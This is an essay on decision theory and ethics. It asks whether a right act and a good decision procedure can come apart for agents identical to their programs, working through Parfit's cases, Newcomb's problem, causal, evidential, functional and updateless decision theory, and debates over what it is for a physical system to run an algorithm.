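# Whether right acts and good procedures can come apart for agents that are identical to their algorithms

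## What is the difference between a right act and a good decision procedure?

Philosophers who study ethics and rational choice distinguish a criterion of rightness, the standard that determines which acts are right or rational, from a decision procedure, the steps an agent follows in choosing an act. The criterion applies whether or not anyone uses it to decide. Most of those who draw the distinction accept that a good procedure can sometimes produce a wrong act. Computer programs challenge that view because a program's choice is just what its code outputs, and some people have concluded that judging the code leaves no separate act to judge. The disagreement is largely between academic decision theorists and researchers who study how to design artificial agents. Both groups use a few thought experiments about agents whose choices someone else can predict.

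### From chess to ethics

A chess player wins only by checkmating the opponent's king. But as MacAskill points out in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019), a player who relied on that standard alone would play badly. Nobody can see a path to checkmate from the opening position, so players use rules of thumb, such as starting with the king's pawn, not bringing the queen out too early, and valuing a rook above a bishop.

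These are good rules, but following them occasionally leads to the wrong move. If White opens by pushing the f-pawn one square and the g-pawn two, and Black moves the king's pawn in between, Black can checkmate with the queen on the second move. A player who never moves the queen early will miss it. The rule is still worth keeping because few opponents open that badly, even though checkmate is the better move in this game.

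The usual reference for the distinction in ethics is Bales's *Act-utilitarianism* (1971), which defends act-utilitarianism against practical objections. Act-utilitarianism is the view that an act is right if and only if it contributes at least as much to good states of affairs as any alternative would. Critics objected that nobody could live by it, and Bales sets out their case at length in a Polish version of the paper, *Czego należy oczekiwać od utylitaryzmu czynów?* (1973). They argued that a bystander who stops to compare the consequences of helping and not helping a drowning man has, in effect, chosen not to help. They also argued that calculating is itself an act, so a consistent utilitarian would first have to calculate whether to calculate, and then whether to make that calculation.

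Bales answers that act-utilitarianism is an account of what makes acts right, and that accepting it does not commit anyone in advance to any particular method of making decisions. These objections may well show that estimating and comparing consequences is a hopeless method, but that would not refute the account. Bales draws a comparison with physics. A person trapped in a burning building who stopped to work out whether the jump would be fatal would die in the flames, but nobody concludes from this that Newton's laws are useless or false. The account of rightness is still useful because it gives people a standard for telling good rules of thumb from bad ones.

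Utilitarians had long made similar remarks. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on consequentialism quotes Bentham, in 1789, denying that his calculation of pleasures and pains should be "strictly pursued previously to every moral judgment". It adds an example from finance, where the criterion of a good investment is its total return, but the best procedure for most savers may be to buy an index fund and leave it alone. Ord (2005), in *Consequentialism and decision procedures*, summarises the consequentialist's position as advice to decide in whatever way will lead to the best outcome. On that reading, the criterion applies both to acts and to ways of choosing them.

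In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) argued that a criterion and a good decision procedure can differ even for an agent who carries out the criterion flawlessly. If he is right, the gap isn't due only to people being slow, biased and short of information, and a faster, better-informed agent might not close it by applying the criterion directly. His example is the Self-interest Theory, on which each person has most reason to do whatever would be best for himself, and acts irrationally if he does what he believes will be worse for himself. Parfit calls someone who never does what he believes will be worse for himself "never self-denying".

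Suppose such a person's car breaks down in a desert at midnight. The only other driver for miles stops, and the stranded man offers a large reward for a lift home, payable on arrival. He cannot lie convincingly, and both of them know that paying will be worse for him once he is home and that he never does what is worse for him. The driver therefore leaves without him. Parfit argues that the man could not have saved himself by resolving to pay, because nobody can decide to do what he knows he will not do. The man applied the theory correctly throughout, and his loss comes from his disposition. By the theory's own standard, he would have done better to make himself trustworthy beforehand, even though paying the reward would then have counted as irrational.

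Parfit takes a second case from the economist Thomas Schelling. A robber breaks into a man's house and threatens to shoot his children one by one unless he opens his safe within five minutes. The police are fifteen minutes away. Handing over the gold in the safe will not help much, since the family could identify the robber's car, which gives him a strong reason to kill them all. The man has a drug that makes people very irrational for a short time, and he swallows it. He reels about the room, telling the robber that he loves his children, so would the robber please kill them. Threats no longer work on him, and the robber's best option is to flee. Taking the drug was rational on any plausible theory, but what the man does under its influence is still irrational. Parfit calls this combination "rational irrationality".

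The case is a counterexample to the principle that if it is rational to acquire a motive and irrational to get rid of it, acting on it cannot be irrational. Parfit rejects a similar principle about beliefs with a story of two people on a desert island. One enslaves the other by threatening to blow them both up, and he always carries out his threats. The slave escapes by coming to believe, sincerely and visibly, that ignoring threats is always rational, which makes it pointless to threaten him. Then the master forgets about this belief, demands a coconut, and threatens again to blow them both up. The former slave refuses, and both die. Parfit says that it was rational to acquire the belief but that the refusal was still irrational.

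Parfit calls a theory self-effacing if it implies that everyone should believe some other theory, because believing the first one makes their lives go worse. Decision theorists now use the word a little more broadly, for any criterion that implies agents should not adopt it as their decision procedure. Parfit held that a self-effacing theory may still be the best theory, though not everyone agrees.

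### Newcomb's problem

The same pattern appears in the theory of rational choice. The standard example is a puzzle that the physicist William Newcomb devised and the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) uses a version in which an agent stands before two boxes. Box A is transparent and holds $1,000, and box B is opaque. A predictor who has been right 99% of the time in similar cases has already forecast the agent's choice and left. She put $1,000,000 in box B if she forecast that the agent would leave box A behind, and nothing otherwise. The agent may take only box B ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing").

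| | Predictor forecast one-boxing | Predictor forecast two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Agent takes B only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Agent takes both | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

In either column, taking both boxes pays $1,000 more than taking one. Yet people who take one box nearly always leave with $1,000,000, and those who take both with $1,000.

In Gary Drescher's variant, both boxes are transparent. The predictor fills box B if and only if she predicts that the agent, on seeing two full boxes, would leave the $1,000 behind. An agent who sees the million in box B would be certain to get $1,001,000 by taking both boxes. Yudkowsky and Soares observe that this has the same structure as Parfit's desert, with the million corresponding to the rescue and leaving the $1,000 corresponding to paying the driver once the danger is over.

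### Four theories of rational choice

Four theories dominate the argument about these cases. Each can be stated as a rule for maximising expected utility, which means weighting the value of every possible outcome by its probability if the agent performs the act, and adding up the results:

EU(a) = Σ P(o if a) × U(o)

Here a is an act, o ranges over the possible outcomes, and U(o) is the value of an outcome to the agent. The theories differ on what the "if" means, and one of them also differs on when the agent should calculate the sum.

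Causal decision theory (CDT) holds that the rational act is the one expected to cause the best results. The predictor has already acted, so the agent's choice can't affect what is in box B. If p is the probability that box B contains the million, one-boxing is worth $1,000,000 × p, and two-boxing is worth $1,000 more for any p. An agent following CDT therefore takes both boxes.

Evidential decision theory (EDT) holds that the rational act is the one you would be most pleased to learn you had performed. Leaving box A behind is strong evidence that box B contains the million, so one-boxing has an expected value of $990,000, against $11,000 for two-boxing. An agent following the standard version of EDT therefore takes one box. In the transparent variant, the agent can already see the million, so its choice gives no further evidence about it, and the agent takes both boxes.

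Yudkowsky and Soares proposed functional decision theory (FDT), under which an agent should choose as if it were setting the output of its decision function everywhere that function is computed. They compare this to two calculators on opposite sides of the globe, which must give the same answer to the same sum if both work properly, though neither affects the other. A predictor with an accurate model of the agent is in effect the second calculator, so an agent following FDT takes one box, even when it can see the million.

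In updateless decision theory (UDT), which grew out of work by Wei Dai, an agent should follow the policy that looked best before it observed anything. A policy is a table that pairs each possible observation with an act, whatever steps produce the act. Before the agent sees the boxes, the best-looking policy includes leaving box A behind if B turns out to be full, because a predictor who foresees this will probably fill B. The agent keeps to that policy after seeing the boxes.

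| | Box B opaque | Both boxes visibly full |
|---|---|---|
| CDT | both boxes | both boxes |
| EDT | B only | both boxes |
| FDT | B only | B only |
| UDT | B only | B only |

FDT and UDT are close relatives. Yudkowsky and Soares mention that their own preferred formal version of FDT also ranks policies.

UDT ranks whole policies in advance, and a policy can include responding to evidence. MacAskill raises the worry that UDT would ignore evidence, using a choice of sandwiches. Someone thought they would prefer avocado, but has since tasted both fillings and found that hummus is better. Would judging by the earlier expectation mean ordering avocado? The researcher Abram Demski replied that it would not, because "order whichever I turn out to like" is a better policy than "order avocado regardless", even from the viewpoint of someone who has tasted neither. In ordinary cases like this one,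 following the best policy and responding to what one has learned lead to the same choice. They differ when somebody else's forecast of the agent's response helps determine what the agent observes.

### Programs, policies and outputs

A program is a fixed set of instructions that turns each input into an output. The following one can play the transparent version of Newcomb's problem:

```
def choose(seen):
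    if seen == "box B is full": return "take B only"
    return "take both boxes"
```

The program is the three lines of text. Its policy is the table that pairs "box B is full" with taking B only, and every other input with taking both. Its output is what it returns on one particular input, such as "take B only" when the input is "box B is full". Since this program exists to make a decision, that output is its choice.

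Many programs share a policy. A longer program might model the predictor, estimate probabilities and compute expected values for several pages, and still give the same two answers. It would have an identical table but a quite different decision procedure. The predictor in Newcomb's problem pays agents according to what it forecasts they will do, regardless of how they decide, and Yudkowsky and Soares rely on this in defending the problem as a fair test. They concede that a game would be unfair if it paid agents for using a particular procedure, but this one pays any agent that predictably one-boxes.

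### Accepting a criterion without running it

The names of the theories are ambiguous. Yudkowsky and Soares note that the formula for EDT can serve as a constraint on rational choice or as a step-by-step method that a person could follow or an engineer could program into a machine. The same is true of CDT, so "I accept CDT" might mean either. The researcher Ben Garfinkel has suggested a notation to distinguish them. R_CDT is the claim that an act is rational only if it can be expected to cause the largest increase in value. P_CDT is the decision procedure that always outputs the acts R_CDT counts as rational. R_CDT is true or false, if there are truths about rationality at all, but P_CDT is something an agent runs or doesn't run, so it can't be true or false.

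The notation extends to the other theories. In Garfinkel's rough formulation of R_UDT, an act is rational only if the best procedure would have chosen it. The best procedure is the one that would yield the most expected value if an agent followed it consistently over a lifetime. R_UDT is still a criterion for acts, even though it assesses them by first ranking procedures.

Someone can accept R_CDT and advise against running P_CDT without contradiction. Suppose an engineer must install a program today. Tomorrow the predictor will read the code and decide whether to put the million in box B, and the day after that the program will face two transparent boxes. Installing a program is an act with effects, so R_CDT applies to it. If the engineer installs P_CDT, the predictor will see that it would take both boxes if it found them full, and will almost certainly leave B empty. If the engineer installs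 the three-line program above, the predictor will almost certainly put the million in. The choice of code causes this difference, so R_CDT favors installing the three-line program.

The argument depends on the order of events. If the predictor had made her forecast last week, from some other evidence about what the engineer would build, code installed today could not change what is in the box, and according to R_CDT the engineer should install a program that takes both boxes.

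People can be in the engineer's position with respect to their own habits. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* entry describes a reconciling view on which a rational person prepares for Newcomb's problem by cultivating a disposition to one-box. A causal decision theorist can call the preparation rational and the resulting one-boxing irrational, much as Parfit calls it rational to take the drug and irrational to rave under its influence. R_CDT is self-effacing in such cases.

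When the three-line program receives the input "box B is full", it returns "take B only", leaving behind $1,000 that it could have taken without losing anything. According to R_CDT, the engineer acted rationally in installing the program, but the program's output is a mistake.

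## What is the argument that a program has no act apart from its procedure?

If the identity argument works, a program has no act separate from its procedure, so nobody can consistently approve of installing the three-line program and also call its output a mistake. Parts of the argument appear in the early work on timeless and updateless decision theory and in later defenses of those theories, but none of the writers discussed below asserts all of it.

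### The premises

1. The agent is its program.
2. The agent's act is the output its program returns on the input it received.
3. Given that program and that input, no other output is possible.
4. Therefore, to grade the act is to grade the program.

Premise 1 implies that there is no one separate from a program's rules who can overrule them. A human chess player with a rule against moving the queen early might see a quick checkmate and break the rule, because the player is more than the rule. But when a program breaks one of its rules, another part of its code causes it to do so.

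Premise 2 leaves no gap between deciding and doing. Yudkowsky (2010) adopts it in a footnote to *Timeless Decision Theory* about a rabbi who avoided a red light by cutting through a gas station. The rabbi thought this was acceptable as long as he intended to buy gas when he turned in and changed his mind only afterward. Yudkowsky gives such passing intentions no weight. He counts whatever an agent controls as its decision, and if a seizure makes the body do something else, he treats that as a chance event after the decision.

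Premise 3 is a point about mathematics. If p is the program and x the input, the act is p(x), and p(x) has only one value. Yudkowsky and Soares say that a decision function that returns "cooperate" on some input does so in every possible world, just as 6288 + 1048 is always 7336. A program that uses random numbers fits the premise only if the numbers count as part of its input.

Statement 4 doesn't follow from these premises alone, because they concern what an agent is and what can happen, not grading. The argument needs a further principle, perhaps that if one thing settles another, the two must get the same grade. That principle is false in general. Suppose a calculator adds every pair of numbers correctly except 6288 and 1048, for which it displays 7335. It is still a good calculator, even though its circuits settle that wrong answer as firmly as they settle all the others. A defender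 of the identity argument has to explain why the principle holds for choices when it fails for sums.

### Four conclusions

It is easy to run together four claims that someone might take from the argument:

- (a) The act is nothing over and above the procedure. Once the program has run on its input, there is no further event of choosing.
- (b) The agent had no alternative.
- (c) An act cannot be graded separately from the program that produced it.
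- (d) Whatever the best program outputs is thereby right.

Statement 4 is conclusion (c). The other three need different support.

| Conclusion | Premises needed | Further assumption needed |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Nothing over and above the procedure | 1 and 2 | None |
| (b) No alternative | 1, 2 and 3 | An alternative must be possible with the same program and input |
| (c) No separate grade | 1, 2 and 3 | If a program settles an output, the two share a grade |
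| (d) The best program's output is right | None | The best program sets the standard for acts |

Conclusion (b) needs premise 1 because someone who merely used a program could have put it aside and done something else. The conclusion also depends on a strict meaning of "alternative", which not everyone accepts.

One can accept conclusion (d) without accepting any of the premises. Someone who believed that people have immaterial souls, and that nothing determines their choices, could still hold that the right act is whatever the best program would output. Garfinkel's R_UDT is close to (d) and includes no claim about what agents are. Conclusion (d) also resembles the principle Parfit rejected, that it cannot be irrational to act on a motive that it is rational to have. Anyone who accepts Parfit's counterexamples, which were about people, but thinks (d) is true of programs has to find the relevant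 difference between people and programs in premise 1.

None of the four conclusions entails all the others. Suppose a program picks one of two answers at random, and the randomness is genuine. Its act is nothing more than the running of the program, so (a) is true, but the program could have given the other answer, so (b) is false.

John Locke's example of a man in a locked room shows that (b) can be true without (a) or (c). The man doesn't know that the door is locked, and he stays because he likes the company. He has no alternative to staying, but we can't infer from this whether his choice is only the running of some procedure. We can also call it a good choice without any opinion on how he made it.

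A lottery shows how (c) might hold where (b) fails. A different ticket could have won, but if the draw was fair, the result was fair, and there is no separate test of whether the right ticket won.

(d) doesn't follow from (c) either, because a shared grade can be good or bad. Suppose a causal decision theorist becomes convinced that the three-line program and its output must get the same grade. They could say that the program was good, so leaving the $1,000 behind was right, or that leaving the $1,000 behind was a mistake, so the program was bad. Conclusion (c) rules out calling the program good and its output a mistake, but it doesn't determine which of those two verdicts to give up.

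Conclusions (c) and (d) can even conflict. Yudkowsky discusses an agent that always picks the option that comes first in the alphabet. Offered "take B only" and "take both boxes", it will pick "take B only", because computers normally sort a capital B ahead of a small one. If the best program takes only box B, then by (d) the agent has acted rightly. But alphabetizing is a bad way to make decisions, so a bad program has produced a right act, which contradicts (c). Yudkowsky himself judges the act and the program separately, since he writes that an alphabetizing agent happens to take the rational action but that it would be wise to switch to some other theory.

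Conclusion (c) is also stronger than Demski's view that assessments of acts and of policies should agree, because (c) implies that they cannot disagree.

### Choosing what an algorithm returns

Wei Dai first stated UDT in *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009), a post on the discussion site LessWrong. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of decision theory* dates the post to 13 August 2009, before the theory had its name. Dai asks readers to imagine that they are an AI's decision algorithm, S, which has its own source code and a string X containing all its memories and sensory data. The question is how S should choose the string Y that it must return.

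Dai remarks that "Run S" is no answer, because the question is what S should be. This is a useful correction to the identity argument. An agent that is its program will do whatever the program outputs, but knowing that doesn't help anyone decide what the program should output.

Dai's own answer is to compare the consequences of S returning Y with the consequences of its returning something else. Every program that calls S on input X will receive the same output, and Dai treats the physical universe as one such program. The post's first example is counterfactual mugging, a puzzle about a predictor called Omega and a fair coin. The AI starts with $100. If the coin lands heads, Omega asks for the $100. If it lands tails, Omega pays the AI $10,000, but only if Omega predicts that the AI would have paid on heads. With a perfect predictor, the AI's average final balance is:

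- if S returns "give $100" on heads: ½ × $0 + ½ × $10,100 = $5,050
- if S refuses on heads: ½ × $100 + ½ × $100 = $100

So S should pay, even though an AI that has seen heads will only lose by paying. The calculation relies on premises 1 and 2, since the agent's choice is what S returns wherever anything calls it, and to that extent it supports (a). But it ranks only the outputs S might return on one input, not S as a whole, and Dai doesn't argue that an output and its program must get the same grade.

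Later that month, Yudkowsky (2009) summarized his own theory, a predecessor of FDT, in *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*. He advises choosing "as though controlling the logical output of the abstract computation you implement", and extends this to every copy and simulation of that computation. This advice would be pointless for an agent that had nothing to decide. To reconcile choice with determinism, he argues that education and upbringing can settle which person is making a decision, but the decision is still up to that person. He therefore accepts that agents are computations without accepting (b), at least in any sense that would mean the decision isn't theirs.

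### Decisions with only one possible result

Yudkowsky's 2010 paper develops this position and accepts premise 3 without qualification. An agent's beliefs and algorithm logically determine its decision. To compare its options, the agent therefore has to imagine logically impossible worlds without yet knowing which ones are impossible. Soares and Fallenstein argue in *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings* that a decision theory for agents embedded in their environments needs a way to reason about such suppositions.

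Yudkowsky illustrates the point with a version of Newcomb's problem by the mathematics writer Martin Gardner. Box B is transparent and contains a paper with a large number on it. The agent gets $1,000,000 if the number is prime, but cannot check whether it is. The predictor chose a prime if and only if she forecast that the agent would take only box B. Gardner thought it obvious that nobody can turn a composite number into a prime by an act of will. Yudkowsky agrees, but says that nobody can change their own decision either, because it has only one value, just as the number is either prime or not.

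He concludes that an agent *determines* the outcome rather than "changes" it, even if she is herself deterministic. He thinks this sounds odd only because people picture the agent as outside physics and competing with it for control. If she is part of physics, her deliberation is part of how physics settles what happens. He defends (a) and premise 3 while still holding that deliberation matters.

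The later paper on FDT similarly distinguishes programs from their outputs. Yudkowsky and Soares write that an agent following FDT asks what would happen if her present decision process reached a different conclusion, not what would happen if she used a different process. They also defend Newcomb's problem as fair by saying that having no say in one's decision procedure is quite different from having no say in one's action. Someone who thought the act and the procedure were the same in every respect could not draw that distinction.

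### The last-moment swerve

Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky and Soares at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, made a version of this argument in a 2019 online exchange with Garfinkel. He said that defenders of two-boxing tend to picture themselves as free agents acting on the world from outside physical law, when they are actually deterministic processes inside the world.

Bensinger imagines someone who resolves to take only box B in every future transparent Newcomb problem. The predictor errs 1% of the time, so the resolution is worth about $990,000 on average, though it sometimes requires leaving $1,000 beside an empty box. The person then finds box B empty, changes their mind, and takes the $1,000.

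From the inside, this swerve feels like an escape from determinism. Bensinger replies that it only reveals which rule the person was running all along, and that they were mistaken about which rule they had adopted. Their weakness of will was part of the process the predictor was forecasting, and people who run that process will usually find box B empty.

The example works only if the predictor takes account of what the agent would do on seeing an empty box. In Drescher's version, she predicts only what the agent would do on seeing two full boxes, so an agent that sees an empty box loses nothing by taking the $1,000 beside it, as the three-line program does.

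With the right predictor, the example supports (a) well. Even a last-moment act comes from the program, and an agent cannot reliably have the reputation of one program while acting on another. But an act can reveal which program was running without showing whether that program is good. A causal decision theorist can agree that the swerve was in the program from the start and still say that a poor program gave the right answer on this input. Bensinger's own position also leaves room to judge the act and the program separately, since he allows that such a process can be right to do something locally incorrect for better results overall. He doesn't assert (b) either. When Garfinkel asked whether he meant that the agent could not have done otherwise, he said no.

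### From the best program to the right act

Conclusion (d) has clearer support in this literature than (c), though mostly from the idea that rational agents should do well. One commenter on Dai's post proposed that S should imagine its creator writing a table with the best output for every possible input, and then return the entry for the input it received. Another commenter called this "pass the buck" decision theory.

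Arbital's *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Analytic Philosophers* gives a similar idea as a formula. "Logical decision theory" is a name for the family that includes FDT and UDT. With slightly simplified notation, the formula is:

Q(s) = [the policy π that maximizes Σ P(o if Q = π) × U(o)](s)

Here Q is the agent's decision algorithm, s is what it observes, and o ranges over the possible outcomes. The algorithm finds the policy with the highest expected utility and looks up what that policy prescribes for s. The act is right because it is part of the best policy. This is (d) with "policy" in place of "program".

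LessWrong's *updateless decision theory* entry once described the optimal agent as the one with the best algorithm, but a later version has "the best policy" instead. Many programs share a policy, so grading an act by its policy does not grade the program that produced it. The later wording therefore fits (d) better than (c).

In the critical review *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz (2018) takes the idea behind FDT to be that a pattern of behavior is rational to the extent that it is good for the agent. This gives an argument for (d) that doesn't rely on the claim that the agent is its program.

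Yudkowsky and Soares come closest to (c) when they say they prefer to reserve the word "rational" for decision procedures that the best theory of normative action endorses. But this is a choice about how to use a word, and they don't derive it from premises 1 to 3. Elsewhere in the paper, they call a single move, refusing to pay a blackmailer, rational.

Yudkowsky's earlier paper gives an example that counts against accepting (d) without restriction. Box A is opaque and contains $1,000,000 if and only if the predictor believes that the agent will choose its box by alphabetical order. An agent that picks box A by calculating expected utilities finds it empty. The best program for this problem chooses alphabetically, and Yudkowsky thinks that an agent able to rewrite itself would have good reason to adopt it. But he denies that this makes choosing alphabetically more rational than maximizing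 expected utility.

Yudkowsky therefore compares agents only on problems in which the payoff depends on what the agent decides and not on how it reaches the decision. He describes an agent, Gloria, who does at least as well on these problems as any other agent, and who takes only box B in Newcomb's problem. But he says he has not shown that causal decision theory is "irrational", or that Gloria is more rational than someone who follows it.

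## What does it mean for an agent to be identical to its algorithm?

The identity argument starts from the premise that the agent is its program. People who discuss this premise often say "algorithm" instead, and both words have several meanings. Conclusion (a), that an act is nothing over and above the procedure, is almost trivial under one of these meanings and doubtful under the others.

### Four things called an algorithm

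In the case of the three-line program for the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, "the algorithm" could mean any of these:

| Sense | In the case of the three-line program |
|---|---|
| Source code | The three lines of text |
| Input-output function | The table pairing "box B is full" with "take B only", and every other input with "take both boxes" |
| One run | What happens in the computer on one occasion, from receiving "box B is full" to returning "take B only" |
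| Machine | The computer that stores the text and executes it |

A computer can run the same text twice, or a different text tomorrow.

Conclusion (a) is true of a run, because the output is the last event in the run, which makes the act part of the procedure as it happened. But people can grade a part separately from the whole. A chess game consists entirely of its moves, and a player can still make one blunder in an otherwise excellent game. This reasoning doesn't carry over to source code, which can sit on a disk for years without anything happening. An act also requires a machine to execute the code, and that machine exists before and after the act.

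Computer scientists also often use "algorithm" to mean a method that can be written as several different programs. Noson Yanofsky's *Towards a Definition of an Algorithm* places algorithms between programs and functions. Quicksort and mergesort, for example, are different algorithms that compute the same function, sorting a list, and programmers have written each of them in many ways. Yanofsky lists changes to a program that leave it essentially the same, and counts two programs as the same algorithm if such changes can turn one into the other.

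In *When are two algorithms the same?*, Blass, Dershowitz and Gurevich (2008) argue that no precise rule for when two algorithms are the same can capture what people mean. One of their examples is Euclid's method for finding the largest number that divides two others. Given 18 and 4, a modern version divides and keeps the remainder, 2, in a single step, while Euclid's own version subtracts 4 from 18 four times to reach the same 2. People can reasonably disagree about whether these are one algorithm or two. The difference disappears on a simple machine that writes numbers as rows of tally marks, because the natural way to divide on it is to subtract repeatedly. Blass and colleagues also describe chains of small changes that lead from one algorithm to a clearly different one, with no obvious point at which the first becomes the second.

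A later paper with the same main title, *When are two algorithms the same?* (2025), rejects the two simplest rules for answering that question. Treating programs as the same algorithm whenever they compute the same function would equate an efficient method with an exhaustive search that takes vastly longer. Requiring identical code would mean that renaming a variable produces a new algorithm. The paper proposes measuring how far apart two programs are instead of classifying them as the same or different. If an agent is its algorithm in this sense, there may be no sharp line between the same agent and a different one.

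Yudkowsky and Soares aren't consistent about which sense they intend. They call an agent's decision function a fixed mathematical function, but also "a collection of rules and methods" for getting from beliefs and goals to an action. Unlike a mathematical function, rules and methods have steps. They take no position on what a computation ultimately is.

Bensinger was more definite in his exchange with Garfinkel. He said the theory is called "functional" rather than "algorithmic" because it is about what an agent's decisions produce, regardless of how the agent reaches them. An agent following FDT can cooperate with any agent that gives the right answers in the relevant dilemmas, whatever computations produce those answers. If Bensinger is right, a defender of FDT needs to restate premise 1 before using it, because an agent that is a function in his sense is not a decision procedure, and evaluating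 the function does not settle whether the steps that compute it are good.

### The calculator stuck on 12

Suppose one calculator works properly and another is broken and always displays 12. Someone enters 7 + 5 on both. The table also includes the calculator from the previous section that gets only one sum wrong.

| | 7 + 5 | 6288 + 1048 |
|---|---|---|
| Working calculator | 12 | 7336 |
| Calculator stuck on 12 | 12 | 12 |
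| Calculator with one faulty sum | 12 | 7335 |

All three give the right answer to 7 + 5. The stuck calculator is useless, but its answer to that sum is still correct. A bad procedure has produced a right output, which is the reverse of what happens in the calculator with one faulty sum. In both cases we reach different verdicts on the output and the procedure, even though nothing inside either device could overrule its procedure.

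The example also shows that a function is different from its output. Call the working calculator's function f and the stuck one's g. Then f(7, 5) = g(7, 5) = 12, but f and g are different functions. A function is the whole table of inputs and outputs, and f(7, 5) is one entry in it. So even if an agent is its function, with no soul or free will in addition, we can still grade a single output by itself.

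### Outputs as parts of a table

A defender of the identity argument can object that sums are a misleading comparison. The right answer to 7 + 5 doesn't depend on how a calculator answers other sums, but when a predictor is involved, what an agent gains from one response can depend on its other responses. So perhaps only the whole table of responses has a value.

The transparent version of Newcomb's problem illustrates this. Suppose the predictor is wrong 1% of the time, and forecasts only what the agent would do on seeing two full boxes. These are the average winnings for the four possible tables:

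| | If B is empty, take both | If B is empty, take B only |
|---|---|---|
| If B is full, take B only | $990,010 | $990,000 |
| If B is full, take both | $11,000 | $10,010 |

Taking the $1,000 when box B is empty adds $10 to the average payoff of an agent that would take only B if it were full, because such an agent rarely finds B empty. The same response adds $990 for an agent that would take both boxes if B were full. Each figure depends on what the agent would do if B were full, so we can't calculate it from the response to an empty box alone.

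This is the best reply to the calculator example, and it succeeds against anyone who assumes that each response always adds a fixed amount to an agent's average. But we can also use the table to grade a single response. If the response to an empty box stays fixed at "take both" and only the response to a full one changes, the average is $990,010 for taking B only and $11,000 for taking both. By this standard, the agent in the top right cell responds well to a full box and badly to an empty one. Demski similarly proposes that FDT can be read as evaluating an algorithm's output given particular inputs.

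The reply therefore gives a different way of grading outputs, which a causal decision theorist, who would take both full boxes, will reject. It is closer to conclusion (d), that whatever the best program outputs is right, than to (c), that outputs have no separate grade. It also gives no way of grading the procedure, because an agent that copied its table from a friend has the same average winnings as one that derived it.

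### Which algorithm is a machine running?

All of this assumes that there is a fact about which algorithm a machine is running. MacAskill's *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* argues that there isn't, using the example of an ordinary calculator and one from a foreign country. The foreign calculator displays a minus sign exactly when the ordinary one doesn't, and is otherwise identical. For 7 + 5, it shows –12. If the minus sign means the same thing there as it does here, the foreign calculator is adding the numbers and then reversing the sign of the answer. If people there put the sign in front of positive numbers, it is doing what the ordinary calculator does in a different notation. MacAskill thinks there are just two physical processes, and no further fact about whether they run the same algorithm.

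He is arguing against FDT. If it is a matter of interpretation whether the predictor's simulation runs the agent's decision function, then so is whether the agent should take one box or two.

Philosophers of computation have a similar example, an electronic gate with two inputs whose output voltage is high only when both input voltages are high. If high voltage stands for "true", the gate computes "and". If low voltage stands for "true", the same gate computes "or", because its output is low whenever at least one input is low. Fresco, Copeland and Wolf conclude in *The Indeterminacy of Computation* (2021) that, except in special cases, a physical system's behavior doesn't determine which function it computes.

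*Author's Reply to Oron Shagrir*, from a debate about whether computation depends on what a system's states represent, holds instead that nothing is indeterminate once someone has specified how the gate behaves at different voltages. This helps with premise 1, because a robot's arm moves in definite ways in response to definite signals, whatever anyone takes the signals to mean. It helps FDT less, because comparing a robot with a predictor's simulation of it requires some way of translating between the two.

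Hilary Putnam raised a more radical doubt in 1988, arguing that every ordinary object, even a rock, runs every automaton that has a finite number of states and receives no input. Suppose the automaton alternates between states A and B. Putnam divides the rock's history from 12:00 to 12:07 into seven one-minute stages and labels the odd-numbered stages A and the even-numbered ones B. No physical state gets both labels, because a rock is never in exactly the same total physical state twice. Under these labels, the rock goes through ABABABA, just as the automaton would.

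Chalmers (1996) replies in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* that Putnam has matched only a single run. To run the automaton, the rock would have to go into state B if it were ever in state A, however it got there. The same must hold for every transition in the automaton's rules, including those that don't occur in this run. The two calculators likewise both display 12 for 7 + 5 but would display different answers for other sums.

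This condition alone is too weak. Chalmers shows that any object containing a clock and a dial can satisfy it for every automaton without inputs. The condition is also too weak for automata with inputs. Chalmers compares a machine that immediately returns zero for every number with one that first calculates whether the number is prime and then returns zero regardless. With an added dial and a record of its inputs, the first machine would count as running the second one's program. He therefore requires that separate parts of a computational state correspond to separate parts of the physical system. But *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) discusses newer results suggesting that stricter requirements may also be too easy to satisfy.

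The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems* describes a more recent proposal by Neal Anderson and Gualtiero Piccinini. They require a physical state to carry exactly as much information about the rest of the computation as the computational state it stands for. A rock warming in the sun fails this test, because its temperature indicates how far the supposed computation has gone, while the label "A" doesn't.

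MacAskill anticipates such accounts and objects that most of them allow one physical process to run many algorithms at once. Part of the US economy might happen to have the same structure as an agent's decision algorithm. An agent following FDT would then have to imagine the economy changing along with its choice of boxes. Demski agrees that a satisfactory account must exclude this, and he counts the problem among the main obstacles to finding one. But he thinks other theories have the same problem, since anyone who believes that an organism's suffering depends on which computations it performs must already assume that there are facts about which computations those are.

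Demski's reply makes it harder to treat the problem as peculiar to FDT, but it has no force against people who reject computational theories of mind, and it doesn't supply the missing account. If MacAskill is right, the problem also threatens the identity argument. There would be a definite fact about which box the robot took but not about which algorithm it was running, so nobody could grade the act by grading the algorithm. The identity argument is safest for programs that engineers have written, since the engineers decided what each voltage would stand for.

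Hardware faults are still a problem. Suppose a cosmic ray hits the computer while the three-line program is running, and the robot takes both full boxes. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, an account on which computation is just a system's causal structure implies that the computer successfully computed some other function. A mechanistic account, on which the parts of a computer have purposes, implies that it failed to compute the right one. The mechanistic answer fits Yudkowsky's treatment of a seizure as a chance event after the decision. It also implies that the agent isn't the machine, because the machine took both boxes without the program choosing to.

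### Which algorithm is "you"?

Even if there are facts about computation, one agent may contain many algorithms. Suppose a household robot has a million lines of code, including the three-line program, which it consults only when it sees two transparent boxes. A predictor who reads only those three lines can predict very well what the robot will do with the boxes, but not how it will fold the laundry.

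Soares discussed the human version of this case in 2022, in notes on an essay by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. Carlsmith had found it strange, almost magical, that someone could control what a distant copy does. Soares answered that if two exact copies are in identical rooms, both are you, so when you act, both bodies move. He added that real cases rarely involve copies of a whole person, and that a predictor usually needs to model only the small part of someone's reasoning that handles the problem at hand.

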